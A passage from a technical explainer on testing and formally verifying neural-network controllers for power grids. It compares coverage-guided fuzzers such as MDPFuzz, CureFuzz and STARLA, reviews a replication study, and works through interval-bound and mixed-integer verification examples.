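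The developer should then repeat the calculation with a simple count of inputs, such as the number of combinations of outage and load level in each suite. If that count predicts the faults as well as the neural score does, the neural score adds nothing to the safety argument. The simple count is also easier to act on, because the developer can see from it which outage to simulate next.

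## How can controllers that act in sequence be tested?

Most coverage experiments use image classifiers, whose answer for one image has no effect on the next image. When a controller acts repeatedly, a tester can choose the starting conditions and perhaps some later disturbances, but the rest of the test depends on the controller's actions.

A failure can also build up over many ordinary steps. Suppose a controller discharges a 100 MWh battery at 20 MW from 1 pm to 6 pm to save fuel. It acts every five minutes, and a test that checked each of its 60 decisions separately would pass them all, because each one respects every limit. At 6 pm a line fails and the city needs 40 MW from the battery, but the battery is empty.

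Conversely, a single bad decision may do no harm. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) ran a driving network in a simulator from 1,000 random starting points, with 100 steering decisions per run. They replaced some decisions with a hard left or right turn. Replacing one decision per run caused no collisions, and replacing half of the decisions caused collisions in only 11.5% of runs. Counting every strange decision as a failure would therefore greatly exaggerate the danger.

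Coverage also needs a new definition. If a developer divides the possible states into 1,000 cells, a run of 200 steps could follow any of 10^600 sequences of cells, which is far too many to test. Counting only which cells the runs reach is feasible, but it ignores the order. Counting pairs of consecutive cells keeps some of the order, and there are at most a million pairs to cover. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also lists criteria that count an agent's actions, or the neurons it activates over a whole run.

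### Neuron coverage in trained agents

*Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) measured basic neuron coverage in two networks that learned the Mountain Car task by trial and error. In this task, a car with a weak engine has 200 steps to climb out of a valley by rocking back and forth.

| Network | Neurons activated during training | Successful test episodes | Correlation of coverage with reward |
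|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 42% | −0.06 |
| B | 86% | 77% | −0.56 |

The network with higher coverage in training did worse in the tests, but two networks with different designs can't establish a trend. The correlations are also hard to interpret because they seem to come from training, when the network's weights were changing and its early actions were mostly random, which could have affected both coverage and reward. Otherwise, a negative correlation might be useful to testers, since it means that episodes which activate more neurons tend to go worse. The study doesn't support using coverage as a sign of a well-trained agent, but like the comparison of classifiers by Dong and colleagues, it doesn't show whether tests with higher coverage find more failures.

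### Steering tests towards rare sequences

MDPFuzz measures coverage over sequences of states instead of neurons. It is a fuzzer, a program that makes many small changes to inputs in search of a crash. Here a "crash" is any serious failure that the developer defines, such as a collision. The method works as follows:

1. Simulate random starting conditions for two hours and keep them in a pool.
2. Pick one from the pool, favouring those where a small change greatly affects the controller's total reward.
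3. Change it slightly and simulate the result.
4. If the run crashes, record it. Otherwise, add the new starting condition to the pool if the reward fell or the sequence of states was rare.

To estimate how rare a sequence is, the method starts with the probability of the first state. For each later state, it multiplies by the probability of the previous and current states occurring in succession, divided by the probability of the previous state. This assumes that the next state depends only on the current one.

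Suppose a grid is either "normal" or "strained". In earlier runs, 70% of steps went from normal to normal, and each of the other three kinds of step accounted for 10%. The grid was therefore normal 80% of the time. The sequence normal, normal, strained, strained has a probability of 0.8 × (0.7/0.8) × (0.1/0.8) × (0.1/0.2), or 4.4%. The sequence strained, normal, strained, normal has a probability of 0.6%. With a threshold of 1%, the method would treat the second sequence as rare, although both states are common.

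Real states are continuous, so MDPFuzz fits a mixture of bell curves to them and multiplies densities instead of probabilities. In 12 hours, it found an average of 81 to 162 crashes in each of five systems, which covered driving, aircraft collision avoidance, a walking robot and a game with three cooperating agents. When Pang and colleagues switched off the rare-sequence rule and kept the reward rule, MDPFuzz found fewer crashes, which they took as strong evidence that the coverage guidance was useful.

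### What happened when others removed the guidance

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found serious bugs in the published code. In the game with three agents, the pool stored the final state of each run instead of its starting state. For the walking robot, about 20% of the attempted changes to the starting conditions left them the same. The version without coverage guidance existed for only one system, and it spent time calculating coverage that it didn't use.

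After fixing the bugs, they repeated the original experiment on four systems. The version without coverage guidance found more failures in all of them except driving, where the full version did better.

They then rewrote the method from scratch and added three more systems. This time they gave each version 5,000 tests, so the time needed to calculate coverage couldn't affect the result. The version without coverage guidance found at least as many failures as the guided version in all seven systems, including 175% more in aircraft collision avoidance and 33% more in driving. Calculating coverage more than doubled the running time in most systems.

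Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three thresholds for what counts as rare and 20 combinations of the other two settings, but none justified using the coverage guidance. They noticed that most of the density values were either close to zero or enormous, as one would expect from multiplying a hundred or more ratios. For example, the product of 100 ratios is about 0.00003 if each is 0.9, and about 14,000 if each is 1.1. The score may therefore be a poor measure of how unusual a sequence is.

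The replication is good evidence against this particular guidance, though it used only five repetitions per system (three for driving) and mainly counted failures rather than distinct causes. It does not show that guidance in general is useless, because both versions favoured runs with low rewards and found more failures than random testing in six of the seven systems.

### Curiosity as a guide

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents CureFuzz, a testing method that uses two small networks to measure how novel each run is. One network has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for each state that the tests visit. Its error falls as a kind of state becomes more familiar, so the average error over a run measures the run's novelty. CureFuzz favours starting conditions that lead to high novelty,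 low reward or a final state that changes a lot when the start changes slightly.

The researchers compared it with MDPFuzz and with G-Model, a method that uses a generative model. They also measured state coverage by dividing each state variable into five bins, except for the walking robot, where they counted kinds of terrain. Each entry gives the coverage and then the number of crashes found:

| System | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
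|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, learned by trial and error | 7.3%, 120 | 5.0%, 158 | 8.0%, 295 |
| Driving, learned by imitation | 6.4%, 86 | 6.7%, 113 | 7.2%, 181 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5.3%, 183 | 6.7%, 138 | 11%, 268 |
| Three cooperating agents | 0.034%, 52 | 0.021%, 185 | 0.059%, 85 |
| Walking robot | 0.065%, 126 | 0.011%, 281 | 0.42%, 658 |

CureFuzz had the highest state coverage in all five systems and found the most crashes in four. The exception was the game with three agents, where G-Model found over twice as many crashes as CureFuzz with about a third of the coverage, because it concentrated on positions near the edge of the playing area. In four of the five systems, a reviewer who used coverage to choose between MDPFuzz and G-Model would have picked the one that found fewer crashes. With ten bins per variable, that falls to three of the five.

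When He and colleagues removed the curiosity score, CureFuzz found fewer crashes in every system, for example 46 instead of 295 in the first driving test. This seems to contradict the replication of MDPFuzz. Curiosity may be a better measure of novelty, or the rest of CureFuzz may be a weak search, since without curiosity it found fewer crashes than MDPFuzz in four of the five systems. He and colleagues also reused the published MDPFuzz code, including its method for changing starting conditions, so the bugs may have affected their comparison. CureFuzz also needs an independent replication.

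### Learning what a failing run looks like

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for episodes in which the agent fails. It joins the beginning of one episode to the end of another at a point where the agent rates its options similarly in both episodes. A classifier trained on earlier episodes predicts which combinations will fail, and the tester runs those to check.

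The classifier works with groups of similar states, and its accuracy depends heavily on the size of these groups. In Cart-Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, accuracy was 63% with 195,073 groups, 97% with 1,035 and 77% with four. Bin counts are also sensitive to bin size, but with the classifier the developer can check each choice of group size against known failures.

STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures in 5,441 Cart-Pole episodes, compared with 1,789 for random testing. In a version of Mountain Car, it found 466 in 2,948 episodes, compared with 390. But these agents were poor, and the Cart-Pole agent failed in about a third of episodes under random testing, so the experiment shows little about how well STARLA finds rare failures.

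The results also include an example of a failure that begins early. In some failing episodes, the cart was close to the right-hand edge of its track and the pole was leaning right. The agent had to push right to save the pole, which took the cart over the edge. It had no good action left in that position, so a developer would need to look for the mistake earlier in the episode.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for dangerous states directly. A search program solves the task itself, and whenever it has to undo a decision, it records the state as dangerous. The tester can then check how the agent behaves in these states.

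### A newer comparison, and no power grids

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Kang, You and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing on Mountain Car, a walking robot and simulated driving. They chose better agents, which failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests. An updated version of MDPFuzz found the most crashes overall, while SeqDivFuzz, which stops runs early if they look too similar to previous ones, found more varied crashes. Random testing remained competitive on simple tasks.

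The researchers attribute MDPFuzz's lead largely to the number of tests it can run. They compared whole methods, so the lead doesn't show that coverage guidance helps.

In their study, a failure counts only if a second, independently trained controller succeeds from the same starting conditions. This check would be useful for power grids because it excludes situations that no controller could handle. It is conservative, since it also excludes avoidable failures that both controllers share.

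None of the experiments in this section tested a controller for a power grid or other infrastructure, though aircraft collision avoidance comes closest. A grid developer could run a similar comparison in Grid2Op, the simulator described earlier, by varying the starting loads and line statuses. The developer would give the same number of runs to random testing, a search guided by line loading, and the same search with a coverage score added, then count the distinct failures each finds. Adaptive stress testing could be a fourth method, since it also controls disturbances during the run.

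### Bounding every input at once

All these methods run a limited number of cases. Formal verification instead calculates bounds on a network's output that hold for every input in a continuous range.

Interval bounds are the simplest version. Suppose a network receives demand x, scaled from 0 to 1, and has two ReLU neurons:

- a = ReLU(2x − 1)
- b = ReLU(1 − x)

It proposes an output of 100 + 40a + 30b MW for a generator limited to 150 MW. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 stays between −1 and 1, so a is between 0 and 1, and so is b. The proposed output is therefore between 100 and 170 MW.

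This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the network respects the limit. It combines the largest a, which occurs at x = 1, with the largest b, which occurs at x = 0. Splitting the range of x gives tighter bounds:

| Range of x | a | b | Output in MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 to 1 | 115 to 130 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 107.5 to 135 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 120 to 147.5 |

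These three short calculations prove that the network's output never exceeds 150 MW for any demand in the range, which no number of samples could prove. But splitting requires too much computation when there are many inputs, for the same reason that counting bins does.

Mixed-integer linear programming can find the exact maximum. It gives each neuron a variable s that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. If the neuron's value before the ReLU is z, with known bounds L < 0 and U > 0, its output h must satisfy four conditions:

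h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ U × s, h ≤ z − L × (1 − s)

With s = 1 these constraints force h to equal z, and with s = 0 they force h to be zero. A solver then searches for the combination of on and off neurons that gives the largest output. In the example, only neuron a can switch. The output is 130 − 30x when a is off and 90 + 50x when it is on, so the exact maximum is 140 MW, at x = 1.

If 100 neurons in a network can switch on or off, there are up to 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations of their states. Solvers can rule out huge groups of combinations at once, but their running time can still grow exponentially with the number of these neurons. A solver that runs out of time can return a valid upper bound, but it may be far too high.

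### Guarantees for grid networks

In 2020, Venzke and colleagues applied this kind of program to networks that approximate optimal power flow, on grids of up to 300 buses. They calculated the worst violation of a limit, the largest distance between the network's output and the best settings, and the largest extra cost. The guaranteed worst cases were up to ten times as bad as the worst that conventional methods had found. Where such a bound is tight, testing has greatly underestimated the worst case.

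Later research, including *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022), moved to the full alternating-current model. This is harder because the power flow equations are no longer linear and don't fit directly into a mixed-integer linear program. In 2025, Giraud and colleagues worked on improving the guarantees during training, so that the worst case gets smaller. Their bound for the 118-bus grid, described at the start, may still be far above the true worst case.

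A guarantee also holds only for the inputs and the grid that the developer specified:

- **Load range.** A proof for loads between 60% and 100% of nominal does not apply at 105%.
- **Load combinations.** If each load can take any value in its range, the worst case may be a pattern that never occurs. The developer can exclude such patterns by adding conditions, for example on total load, but has to justify each one.
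- **Outages.** Removing a line changes the equations, so each outage or combination of outages may need its own proof.
- **Grid data.** If the file gives a line too high a capacity, the proof will allow overloads on the real line.

### Why long sequences are hard to verify

Interval bounds can become useless after a few control steps. Suppose a controller measures the difference between a line's loading and its target at each step and removes half of it. A difference between −1 and 1 shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step, and to between about −0.001 and 0.001 after ten.

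A simple interval calculation that ignores the link between the difference and the correction greatly overestimates the remaining difference. If the difference is between −1 and 1 and the correction is between −0.5 and 0.5, the calculation adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its range is −58 to 58, although the real difference has almost disappeared.

Better methods keep track of this link, but they need more computation. One approach puts a copy of the network for every step into a single program, which would also have to include the grid's behaviour between steps. A controller with 100 neurons that acts every five minutes would need 28,800 on-off variables for one day.

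Sometimes a developer can avoid this by proving that every state in some safe range leads, after one step, to a state in the same range. A controller that starts in that range can then never leave it. In the example, any difference between −1 and 1 leads to one between −0.5 and 0.5, so one short proof covers every later step.

The proof must also include disturbances. If changes in demand can shift the difference by up to 0.4 in either direction at each step, the difference stays within 0.9 and the proof still holds. If they can shift it by up to 0.6, the difference can exceed 1, and the smallest range the controller is certain to keep it in is −1.2 to 1.2. The developer then has to show that the line can tolerate a difference of 1.2, or change the controller.
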